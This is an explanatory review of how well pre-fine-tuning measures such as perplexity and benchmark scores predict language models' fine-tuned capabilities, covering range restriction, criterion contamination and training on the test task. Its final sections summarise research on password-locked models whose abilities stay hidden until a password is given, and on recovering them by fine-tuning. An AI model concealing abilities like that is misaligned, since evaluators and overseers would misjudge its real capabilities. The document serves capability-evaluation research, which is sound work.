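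The researchers fine-tuned 61 base and instruction-tuned models on each of 24 benchmarks. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, and the largest had about 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples. Each model went through the training data five times, and the researchers trained an adapter rather than all of the model's weights. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This gave 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models, selected from at least three times as many runs. If a model did not improve, they kept its original score.

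After fine-tuning, agreement between rankings rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, changed the most. Before fine-tuning, its ranking was almost unrelated to most of the others, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23. Afterwards, the average was 0.74. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The table shows the average tau over all pairs, including results for models that saw five sample questions with answers in the prompt but had no fine-tuning.

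| | Direct | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Benchmarks with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The examples in the prompt closed more than a third of the gap, so an evaluator who cannot fine-tune a model can still use them to make direct scores more comparable. The second row helps rule out large random error in short tests as the cause of the disagreement before fine-tuning, because the disagreement did not shrink on the larger benchmarks.

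The common factor also became stronger after fine-tuning. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance in direct scores and 86% in fine-tuned scores, while the second component's share fell from 13% to 7%. If all 24 benchmarks correlated equally with one another, that correlation would be about 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.85 after, by the formula above. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component explained 93% of the variance after fine-tuning. Models pretrained with more computing power scored higher on this component.

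Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weaker factors in direct scores partly reflect unequal practice on the test tasks. If so, an evaluator might do better to look for the strongest common factor than to study a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. However, evening out practice does not remove all real differences between models. Even after fine-tuning, 14% of the variance lies outside the first component, and whatever part of that is not noise comes from models doing better or worse on some tasks than expected from their overall level.

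### Perplexity before fine-tuning as a predictor

The most useful result for an evaluator who has only the original model is a comparison of perplexity before fine-tuning with scores after it. Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. All the models came out before then, so none could have memorised the texts. Models split text into tokens differently, so the team measured the bits each model needed per byte of text, which puts perplexity on a common scale. They left out the eight Gemma models because the testing software gave unreliable figures for them.

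For base models, the average tau between the two was 0.78, so perplexity put about 89% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. The 33 base models make 528 pairs, so on a typical benchmark perplexity ordered about 470 correctly and reversed about 58.

The tau of 0.78 is the closest thing in the study to a validity coefficient, but it is on a different scale from those in personnel psychology. If both measures followed bell curves, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.94, far above the 0.42 for structured interviews. This comparison makes perplexity look better than it should, because the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and such a wide spread raises the correlation.

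How well perplexity predicted the order also depended on the text used. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, perplexity on StackExchange questions had a tau of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for Wikipedia. For NQ-Open, Wikipedia did better, at 0.88 compared with 0.78. That makes sense, since StackExchange contains more worked technical problems and Wikipedia contains more facts. Evaluators interested in one subject should probably measure perplexity on text close to that subject, although with so many combinations of texts and benchmarks, some differences will arise by chance.

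For the 20 instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51, so perplexity ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. Instruction tuning tends to improve a model's benchmark scores but make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppose one base model has a loss of 0.60 bits per byte and another has a loss of 0.65. Heavy instruction tuning raises the first model's loss to 0.70, while lighter tuning raises the second's to 0.66. Perplexity now ranks the second model higher, even if the first would still learn a new task better.

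The models' order after fine-tuning supports this explanation. On the overall factor, the instruction-tuned version of a model mostly ended up close to its base version. The two versions of the largest Qwen model took the top two places, and the two versions of the largest Gemma model came next. Instruction tuning apparently changed how well the models predicted text much more than it changed what they could learn from further training.

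This matters because most models people use are instruction-tuned, and an outside evaluator may not have access to the base version, especially of a commercial model. The developer does have access and could measure the base model's perplexity before instruction tuning.

Other studies show how much the result depends on which models researchers compare. In the study of 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity identified the better of two models less than half the time. Zeng and colleagues built other measures from pretraining that cut the prediction error by more than half, so models of equal size may still differ before fine-tuning in ways that predict the outcome. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) examines federated training, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. The models' ranking by perplexity changed after further training on text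 from GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

### From an order to a score

Even with a perfect ranking, a developer would not know what score to expect. If three models scored 78, 79 and 80 after fine-tuning instead of 40, 60 and 80, their order would be the same, and so would tau. To forecast scores from perplexity, an evaluator would first have to fine-tune several other models on the task, which is expensive and, for a dangerous task, risky.

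If fine-tuned scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points across models, a correlation of 0.94 would still leave forecast errors with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Roughly one forecast in twenty would be wrong by more than 10 points. Such forecasts are accurate enough to choose a promising model for a project, but may not be accurate enough to show that a model's fine-tuned score will stay below a fixed limit.

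The common factor has a similar weakness. If it explained 86% of the variance on the same benchmark, an evaluator who knew a model's exact level on the factor would still make prediction errors with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate that level before fine-tuning, which adds error.

### How far the result reaches

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. In 22 of the 24, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, so the model never writes one itself. Zhang and colleagues dropped seven benchmarks with written answers because they took too long to run or were too hard for the small models. A model that learns to pick the right option in a biology exam may still be unable to plan an experiment, and the study doesn't show whether perplexity would predict the second ability as well as the first.

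They also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Most of the models that failed were very small, so this was a reasonable way to avoid comparing scores near chance. But the results therefore describe tasks on which the training worked for most models, and an evaluator does not know beforehand whether a new task will be one of them.

The adapters may also limit the findings. Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when a model has a lot to learn. The training in this study may therefore have drawn out and refined abilities the models largely had already, more than it taught new ones. Full fine-tuning on a large body of specialised text could produce a different ranking.

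Finally, the models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned are small and fairly ordinary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table includes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest of these. Zhang and colleagues also did not set out to include models from which a developer had removed a particular subject. Such a model could predict Wikipedia articles very well and rank near the top on general ability, but still be slow to learn the missing subject.

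## Range restriction: why a good predictor can look useless among similar models

The models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned differed so much in size that almost any measure of general strength would have put most of them in the right order. Evaluators often have to compare models that are much closer together, such as the latest releases from a few leading developers, and the same measure can seem worthless for that. Psychologists call this range restriction. A correlation changes, and usually drops, when the cases studied vary less than the population of interest. Range restriction can hide a good predictor, but people can also easily blame it for weak results when the predictor is bad.

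### How selection shrinks a correlation

Suppose direct scores correlate at ρ (the Greek letter rho) with fine-tuned scores across a broad population of models, and put both scores on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. The best straight-line forecast of a fine-tuned score is then ρ times the direct score, and the variance of the forecast errors is 1 − ρ². Now keep only models with similar direct scores, so that the standard deviation of those scores falls from 1 to u. The part of the fine-tuned score that the direct score predicts now has a variance of only ρ²u². The errors stay as large as before, because choosing models by direct score does not change whatever else makes one model learn better than another. The correlation among the selected models is therefore

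r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If ρ is 0.8 and the selected models have a quarter of the full spread, the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.04), or about 0.63, so the correlation is about 0.32. The table gives more cases, including a ρ of 0.94, which is roughly equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' tau of 0.78 for perplexity.

| Spread of selected models (u) | r when ρ = 0.8 | r when ρ = 0.94 |
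|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The forecasts are as accurate among the selected models as in the broad population. Suppose fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the broad population. With a ρ of 0.8, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 9 points in both groups. But the selected models' fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of only 9.5 points, so guessing their average for every model would do almost as well, and the direct score looks useless. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) makes the related point that selecting directly on a predictor distorts the correlation but not the slope of the forecasting line.

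### Correcting for restriction

To estimate the correlation in the full population from the one in the selected group, we can turn the formula round:

ρ = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

With an r of 0.32 and a u of 0.25, the correction recovers a correlation of 0.8. This is valid only if the relation is a straight line and the errors are equally large over the whole range, including cases that nobody has observed.

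Both assumptions can fail for language models. Weak models all score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, even when they differ in other ways, so their direct scores predict very little. A correction based on weak models would assume the scores predict just as little among strong models, and so underestimate how well the test works for them. Strong models might also respond to fine-tuning more uniformly than weak ones. A study of strong models alone would then find small prediction errors, and the correction would make the test look more accurate across the whole population than it is.

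The correction also magnifies chance errors. If researchers find an r of 0.32 in 50 independent models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.55. Correcting with a u of 0.25 raises the estimate to 0.8 but widens the interval to between 0.16 and 0.93, so the data would also fit a nearly useless predictor.

The formula is for direct restriction, where researchers select cases by their scores on the predictor, such as by comparing only models that score above 80% on a test. Restriction is indirect when they select cases by something else. For example, studying only models with seven billion parameters also narrows the range of perplexity, because larger models usually predict text better.

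Indirect restriction can do more than shrink a correlation. If every model in a study is the same size, and all the relations are straight lines, the correlation between perplexity and fine-tuned score becomes

r = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here ρ is the correlation between perplexity and fine-tuned score across all sizes, a is the correlation of size with perplexity, and b is the correlation of size with fine-tuned score. We count lower perplexity as better, so all three are positive. If ρ is 0.94 and a and b are both 0.95, the correlation among models of equal size is 0.38. It falls to about zero when a and b are 0.97, and to −0.52 when they are 0.98. We therefore can't infer much about models of one size from a very high correlation across sizes. Perplexity may predict fine-tuned scores mainly because it tracks model size, which an evaluator often knows already.

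### The wartime pilot trial

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces trained men who had failed its tests and so found out how rejected applicants would have done.

The Army began choosing its pilots, navigators and bombardiers with aptitude tests in 1942. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes two rounds of screening. Between 25% and 50% of applicants failed a written examination, depending on the period. Those who passed took a longer set of tests, and psychologists combined the results into a score from 1 to 9 for each job, called a stanine. By the end of 1944, the minimum stanines disqualified about 70% of the men who took this second set of tests.

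The psychologist Robert Thorndike wrote the book's chapter on the trial. Statisticians already had formulas to correct for screening, but he thought they should check the formulas' assumptions against real results. They also had not fully solved some problems, such as how to correct for several screenings in a row. He expected actual results to convince laymen more than calculations of what would have happened without screening.

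In the second half of 1943, recruiters accepted about 1,300 men for pilot training regardless of their scores on the written examination, provided they passed a physical examination. The men took the full test battery, but the Army left their stanines out of their service records, so their instructors could not know which men the tests predicted would fail. Of the 1,143 men who started training, 265 (23%) became pilots. None of the men with a pilot stanine of 1 became pilots, while about a quarter of those with a 4 or 5 did.

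Psychologists usually quote the trial's results from Thorndike's 1949 textbook. The pilot stanine correlated with success at 0.64 in the whole group, but at only 0.18 among men who would have qualified under the normal rules. A study of only the qualified men would have made the battery look nearly worthless.

The formula for direct restriction explains much of this drop but probably not all of it. The correlation would fall from 0.64 to 0.18 if u were 0.22, but keeping only the top 15% of a bell curve gives a u of about 0.44, which would lower the correlation to about 0.35. Chance may account for some of the difference, since the qualified men were a small part of a group of about a thousand. The two rounds of screening may also have narrowed the group in ways that a formula for a single cut does not capture.

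Milder selection had much less effect. When the Army's psychologists excluded only the men who would have failed the written examination, 540 of 1,036 remained. The correlations between the battery's tests and success in the early stages of training fell by about 0.05 on average, and the pilot stanine's correlation fell by about the same amount. This was indirect restriction, because the men were selected by a test other than the ones being evaluated.

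A selected group can also have a high average without much loss of validity. DuBois reports that 356 West Point cadets had higher stanines than ordinary recruits, yet their best stanine still correlated at 0.50 with success in elementary pilot training, about as well as in other groups. A narrow spread of scores lowers a correlation, but strong candidates' scores are not necessarily close together.

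A low correlation in a selected group also doesn't prove that selection caused it. In a hurried class of 1942, the Army required a stanine of at least 5 from men who had never flown, and the stanine barely predicted which of them would graduate. Among classmates who had flown before, its correlation with graduation was about 0.4. DuBois thinks the unusual training probably contributed to the low correlation among the men who had never flown. The minimum stanine must have contributed too, but we can't tell from one class how much each mattered.

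### How much should researchers correct?

Most employers cannot repeat the Army's trial, so psychologists have to estimate u, and they disagree about how. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, but few of them report how much the applicants' scores varied. Researchers usually took an average u from the few that did and applied it to the rest.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that corrections for range restriction were often far too large. Without the corrections they considered unsound, the estimated average validity of most leading selection methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and that of general cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

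The argument turns on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. Applicants' scores are available mainly from predictive studies, where the employer may have used the test to decide whom to hire, so restriction can be severe. But most studies are concurrent, and the employer almost always chose the people in them in some other way, which restricts their scores on the new test only indirectly. For indirect restriction,

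u² = 1 − c²(1 − v²)

where c is the correlation between the new test and whatever the employer used to hire, and v is the restricted spread of the latter divided by its full spread. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants, v is about 0.41. With a c of 0.5, u is then 0.89, so even such strict hiring would hardly narrow the scores on the new test. With a c of 0.9, u would be 0.57.

Oh and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence of less restriction in concurrent studies. They cite older meta-analyses that found roughly equal validity in the two kinds of study, which would be surprising if restriction differed greatly. They also say that average u is about 0.70 for cognitive ability tests and about 0.90 for personality tests, so one rule for all tests would be wrong. Where researchers do not know the applicants' spread, they recommend estimating it from national data on job applicants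 and adjusting it downward, because the applicants for any one job vary less.

*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) adds that employers select on ability even when they give no ability test, because the qualifications they ask for and the interviews they hold are both related to ability. People also tend to end up in jobs whose difficulty suits them. The paper also objects that the new estimate for cognitive ability combines simple and complex jobs, although ability matters more in complex ones.

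Defenders of the lower estimates accept that range restriction can be serious in concurrent studies. But they think this happens only when c is above about 0.7 and hiring is very selective, a combination they consider implausible for the average study. When u is unknown, they would rather leave a correlation uncorrected and warn that it is probably too low than risk inflating it.

The choice matters most when the true u is low. An observed correlation of 0.25 is corrected to 0.28 with a u of 0.90 and to 0.35 with a u of 0.70. Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about people whose scores nobody recorded, and the formulas can't settle that. The critics are right that missing data do not show that there was no restriction, but that does not justify borrowing a figure from a different kind of study.

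Evaluators of language models can calculate u instead of guessing it, because they can give the same battery to any model whose weights are public and measure the spread in both the full population and the selected group.

### Fifty models of the same size

Zeng and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, so the resulting models differed in training but not in size. Thirty-five of these combined seven training objectives with five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. Ten more used other mixtures of web pages, code, books and encyclopedia articles, and the last five used labelled text or only documents of certain lengths.

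They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. The table gives the percentage of the 1,225 pairs in which each measure correctly predicted which model would do better after fine-tuning. "Few-shot" means the prompt contained one or more solved examples.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | With retrieved document | From memory |
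|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot, with retrieved document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Gap-filling perplexity measures how badly a model restores missing stretches of text. The few-shot test with a retrieved document was the best single measure overall. It predicted performance on questions answered from memory much better than the few-shot test on those same questions, which did no better than a coin toss. A test that closely resembles the later task is therefore not always its best predictor.

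Zeng and colleagues also trained a program to combine all five measures. They repeatedly split the variants at random, fitted the program to pairs from 30 of them and tested it on pairs from the other 20. It was right for 75%, 73% and 75% of pairs on the three kinds of task. Used alone, the few-shot test with a retrieved document was right for 69%, 72% and 68% on the same splits. A program fitted to one kind of task worked nearly as well on the others, at 71% to 73%.

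These figures may be too optimistic for models from different developers. A variant in the test group often closely resembled variants in the group used for fitting, with the same objective but a different learning rate. The program could also learn that models with higher ordinary perplexity tended to do better after fine-tuning in this collection. Always choosing the model with higher perplexity would have been right for 62% to 67% of pairs, but nobody would have known to do that without fine-tuning some of the models first.

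Accuracy depended heavily on how far apart two models scored after fine-tuning. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, the combined measure and the best few-shot test were right about half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, they were right about 90% of the time. The overall accuracy of about 75% therefore partly reflects how many close pairs the collection contained. Most of the variants scored between about 69 and 75 on common-sense reasoning after fine-tuning, and accuracy would probably have been higher in a collection with a wider spread.

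Range restriction would produce this pattern in a measure that works. Ordinary perplexity instead became less accurate as the differences grew.

### Why restriction does not explain the perplexity result

Simple range restriction cannot explain why perplexity works across sizes in the study by Zhang and colleagues but fails within one size in this study. Perplexity's accuracy of 33% here is a tau of about −0.34, while Zhang and colleagues found a tau of 0.78 for base models. Under the formula for direct restriction, r always has the same sign as ρ, so shrinking the spread of a positive correlation brings accuracy down towards 50% but never below it. Even if u were 0.1, a correlation of 0.94 would leave perplexity right for about 59% of pairs.

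Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the 50 variants were independent, a tau of −0.34 would be more than three standard errors below zero. They are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker, but perplexity also did worse than chance on the other two kinds of task.

The training objectives explain part of the reversal. Training some variants to fill gaps rather than predict the next token worsened their ordinary perplexity, which measures only next-token prediction, but improved their scores after fine-tuning. Among the variants trained to predict the next token on the standard mixture of data, perplexity was between 2.53 and 2.58, and common-sense scores after fine-tuning were about 70 to 71. The gap-filling variant with the highest learning rate had a much worse perplexity of 3.27 but scored about 75. Gap-filling perplexity has the opposite bias, which may be one reason it was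 a much better predictor here.

But perplexity was also misleading when the objective stayed the same. Five variants learned to continue a text from a given opening, at learning rates from low to high. As the learning rate rose, perplexity worsened from 2.54 to 2.62, while the common-sense score after fine-tuning rose from 70 to more than 73. Higher learning rates may have moved the models further from their common starting point, which could have made them worse at predicting ordinary text but easier to adapt, though the study does not test this.

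Indirect restriction could produce such a reversal, because the study held size constant. Perplexity might predict learning well across sizes only because larger models are better at both prediction and learning, in which case it could be a poor predictor among models of the same size. But the two studies also used different texts to measure perplexity, different tasks and different ways of making the models, so comparing them cannot show how much of the reversal is due to size. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one large collection of models in the same way, then calculate tau both for all pairs and for pairs of equal size. It should use only models trained to predict the next token, since developers usually train models that way.

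Until somebody does this, Zeng and colleagues' result is best read as a warning about using perplexity to compare models of the same size, especially if they were trained differently.

### Which population matters for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable of the day, are few, and their scores on many tests are close together. If a battery has a validity of 0.8 across a broad population, and frontier models have a quarter of the full spread, the expected correlation among them is only 0.32. Researchers would need about 76 independent frontier models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero, compared with about ten models drawn from the whole range. A study that finds no correlation among a handful of frontier models is very weak evidence against a battery.

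Random error in the tests also matters more when models are alike. Suppose chance accounts for 5% of the variance in a test's scores across the broad population. If the scores of the models being compared have a quarter of the full spread, their variance is only 6.25% of the original, and chance accounts for four-fifths of it. A battery that is long enough for a wide range of models may therefore be too short for frontier models. Using four times as many similar questions would cut the variance due to chance to a quarter.

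Range restriction does not justify correcting every low correlation upwards. An employer has a natural population to correct to, the people who apply for the job. Researchers studying language models have to choose a population, and they can make almost any sensible measure look excellent by including enough tiny models. A corrected correlation is useful only if it describes the models that people will make decisions about.

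Someone searching a public library for models that could become dangerous after fine-tuning has to consider models of every size, so they need the correlation across the whole range. If a study covered only large models, it makes sense to correct its result to the range in the library. Someone who has to say which of three new frontier models would learn a dangerous skill best needs the correlation among frontier models, not one corrected to a population that includes models a hundredth of their size.

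A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how many points the forecast is likely to be off by. Models of many sizes can help estimate the slope of the forecasting line if the line is straight. The estimate of the error should come from the models most like the new one, because strong models may vary more than weak ones in how they respond to fine-tuning, and a small average error among weak models would then be misleading. A new frontier model may also score higher than every model used to fit the line. The forecast then depends on the line continuing beyond the data, and correcting for range restriction can't show whether it does.

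## Criterion contamination: when the fine-tuned score measures the wrong thing

Range restriction can mislead researchers even when every score in a study is accurate. Other errors come from the criterion, which here is the fine-tuned score used to measure what a model can learn. That score may reflect factors unrelated to learning, and it may miss part of what the model can learn.

### How a criterion goes wrong

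In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) observed that psychologists always insisted on validating their tests but had given little systematic thought to the outcomes they validated them against. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) summarises the four kinds of bias they described:

- Criterion deficiency: the criterion omits something that belongs in it.
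- Criterion contamination: the criterion includes something that does not belong in it.
- Scale unit bias: equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in performance. For a model, going from 90% to 95% may take much more learning than going from 40% to 45%.
- Criterion distortion: the parts of the criterion have the wrong weights, as when an average over biology topics counts a harmless topic as much as a dangerous one.

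In the classic case of contamination, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Put test scores and true performance on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the supervisor adds c points to the rating for every standard deviation of test score, the correlation between test and rating is

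r = (ρ + c) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ)

With a ρ of 0.4 and a c of 0.5, the validity coefficient is 0.70. Even a worthless test, with a ρ of zero, would have a coefficient of 0.45, which is higher than Sackett and colleagues' estimate for structured interviews.

Contamination can also lower a coefficient. SIOP notes that supervisors' ratings depend heavily on how much they like an employee. If liking adds as much variation to the ratings but is unrelated to both the test and the work, the coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the contamination is related to the battery.

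Criterion contamination is different from what AI researchers call "benchmark contamination", which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If some models have memorised answers to only the battery (the predictor) or only the later test (the criterion), their scores on that measure will be too high and the validity coefficient will usually fall. If the same models have memorised answers to both, the coefficient can rise, because the leaked answers raise their scores on both measures.

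### Training on the test task

A model can also have an unfair advantage without having seen any test questions. For example, developers may include question-and-answer material in pretraining, or choose training data according to how much it improves benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and provided some of the clearest early evidence for it. They consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but the practices make models hard to compare.

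They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports had begun to mention such practices around then. To compare models that had used the same pretraining compute, they fitted

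accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the point below which models score no better than chance, and α is how steeply accuracy rises with compute beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

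| Advantage of newer models, in percentage points | Before fine-tuning | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it.

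To check whether practice alone could create such gaps, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the older models with copies of them fine-tuned on the same data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed only the form of the questions. ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense questions) normally don't show the model a list of options, and instead compare the probability the model assigns to each answer. In this form, newer models had hardly any advantage. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to under one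 point. Memorised questions would not easily explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same. Newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. The MMLU training questions came from other benchmarks and, as Wang and Heckel point out, mostly tested reading comprehension. They could have taught the older models how to answer such questions but probably not much of the knowledge that MMLU covers. But 600,000 mathematics examples could have taught the older models some of the mathematics that newer models had learned in pretraining. The GSM8K gap may therefore have been partly a real difference in ability, which fine-tuning then removed.

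### What unequal practice does to a validity coefficient

In this study, unequal practice distorted mainly the direct scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that a model's performance before adaptation may not reliably predict its performance afterwards.

Practice also contaminates the fine-tuned score if fine-tuning is too brief to remove the head start that practice gives. Suppose that only ability and practice affect scores, that they vary independently across models, and that they add equal variance to direct scores. If fine-tuning removes every head start, direct and fine-tuned scores correlate at 0.71, which is also the correlation between direct scores and ability. If half of each head start survives, direct and fine-tuned scores correlate at 0.95. A study with short fine-tuning runs would therefore make the battery look much better at measuring ability than it is.

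Whether the surviving head start counts as contamination depends on whose fine-tuning the evaluator wants to predict. Someone limited to a short run benefits from the model's earlier practice, so an evaluator worried about such people should leave the head start in the criterion. It matters much less for someone with plenty of data and computing power.

Equal preparation can also make later scores easier to predict. Among the older models, a linear fit to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, models began to beat chance at about the compute used for Pythia 6.9B. Afterward, they began to beat it at about the compute used for Pythia 410M, which has about 17 times fewer parameters. Models that score at chance before fine-tuning can therefore have differences that show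 up after modest training.

### Preparation without a training set

Zhang and colleagues later extended equal preparation to 24 benchmarks and found that it made rankings agree more. But many tests have no suitable training set, and results can depend on the choice of substitute. Wang and Heckel developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the expected answer format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's other questions several times, and training rewards the most common answer to each.

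They applied this to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' reported scores averaged 27% above the original's, but the gap almost vanished once all the models had the same preparation. Some versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so fine-tuning had probably given them more than practice.

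The method trains on the test questions, but not their answers. To check whether this inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly the same. Changing the single starting question shifted accuracy by less than 1%.

This method works well for removing unequal practice but poorly for showing what a model could be taught. Rewarding a model's most common answer helps only if that answer is usually right, and Wang and Heckel acknowledge that this stage can fail when a model lacks basic competence at a task. A model that knows nothing about a subject would mostly learn to repeat its own mistakes. An evaluator who used the resulting score as the criterion for dangerous biology would miss what a model could learn from biology texts.

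### Shared questions, unequal effort and biased graders

Study design can also cause contamination, because the battery and the later test may share questions or a format. If both are multiple-choice, a model that is good at that format will do well on both, whatever it knows about the subject. The shared format raises the validity coefficient unless fine-tuning gives every model enough practice with it.

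The training data can also share too much with the final test. *GDPevo* (2026) describes a benchmark of 24 groups of business tasks, each with five tasks for practice and five for testing. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test, a better score may mean only that the AI agent has reused a template. The coefficient will then usually fall unless the battery also involves such templates, in which case it may rise. But if the practice tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn. The benchmark's designers therefore specify in advance what should carry over from practice and what will be new.

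Evaluators may also put more effort into models that already scored well. Suppose a battery has no validity. The models' typical fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 3 points. The evaluators do one run for each model in the lower half of the direct scores, but do ten for each model in the upper half and keep the best result. The extra runs raise the upper half's scores by about 4.6 points on average, which gives the battery a validity coefficient of about 0.3. Trying harder with models that scored poorly would instead lower the coefficient.

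Zhang and colleagues tuned every model with the same effort, so this probably did not affect their results much. But when fine-tuning failed to improve a model, they also used its direct score as the criterion, which would tend to inflate the validity of direct scores slightly.

Automatic graders are another source of contamination. A grader, often another language model, may give higher scores to long or confident answers. If the same grader marks both the battery and the fine-tuned answers, this bias will tend to raise the coefficient. If the battery is multiple-choice, style doesn't affect its scores, so the grader's bias in marking the fine-tuned answers will usually lower the coefficient.

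A grader can also make the opposite error and reject good answers because of their wording. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, one task was to explain why a piece of code was wrong. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if a program that compares the meaning of texts found it close enough to a reference explanation. A model that found a different but real fault could therefore fail.

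### What a fine-tuned score can miss

Criterion deficiency is harder to notice than contamination, because the data contain no sign of what the score leaves out. It can also make a battery look more predictive than it is. Suppose a dangerous ability depends equally on knowledge and on practical planning, which are unrelated. If the battery correlates at 0.8 with knowledge and not at all with planning, its correlation with the whole ability is 0.57. A researcher who fine-tunes the models and gives them only a knowledge exam would report 0.8.

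Employers face this problem when they validate a hiring test against success in training. Under the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection (reproduced in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations), employers should show that the training is relevant to the job, and criteria that consist of written tests get especially close review. By that standard, a higher multiple-choice score after fine-tuning would be weak evidence about practical danger.

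Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability if fine-tuning does not bring it out. Researchers can measure how much was missed only if they know what the model can do. Two studies made this possible by hiding abilities that a password reveals. The model's score with the password is then the reference level for its score after fine-tuning, without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* covers coding, mathematics, explanations of faulty code and MMLU. With good worked examples, fine-tuning recovered nearly all the hidden performance on every task except the explanations. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of that performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information.

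The fine-tuned models' explanations stayed well below the reference level, no matter how many reference explanations the models were trained on. The hidden ability came from reinforcement learning, which had produced better explanations than imitating the references could. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on examples from the model whose ability they had hidden, the explanations came very close to the reference level. So the training examples caused most of the shortfall.

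Weak examples were a problem on other tasks too. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a less able model, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More examples did not close the gap. This matters for evaluators testing a model on a task that no available person or model does well.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to judge answers but no worked examples. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and the explanations if the model's starting answers were good enough. It did worse on mathematics when the starting answers imitated those of a very weak model, because so few were correct that there was little to reward. When the starting answers were random text, reinforcement learning could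 not recover the ability.

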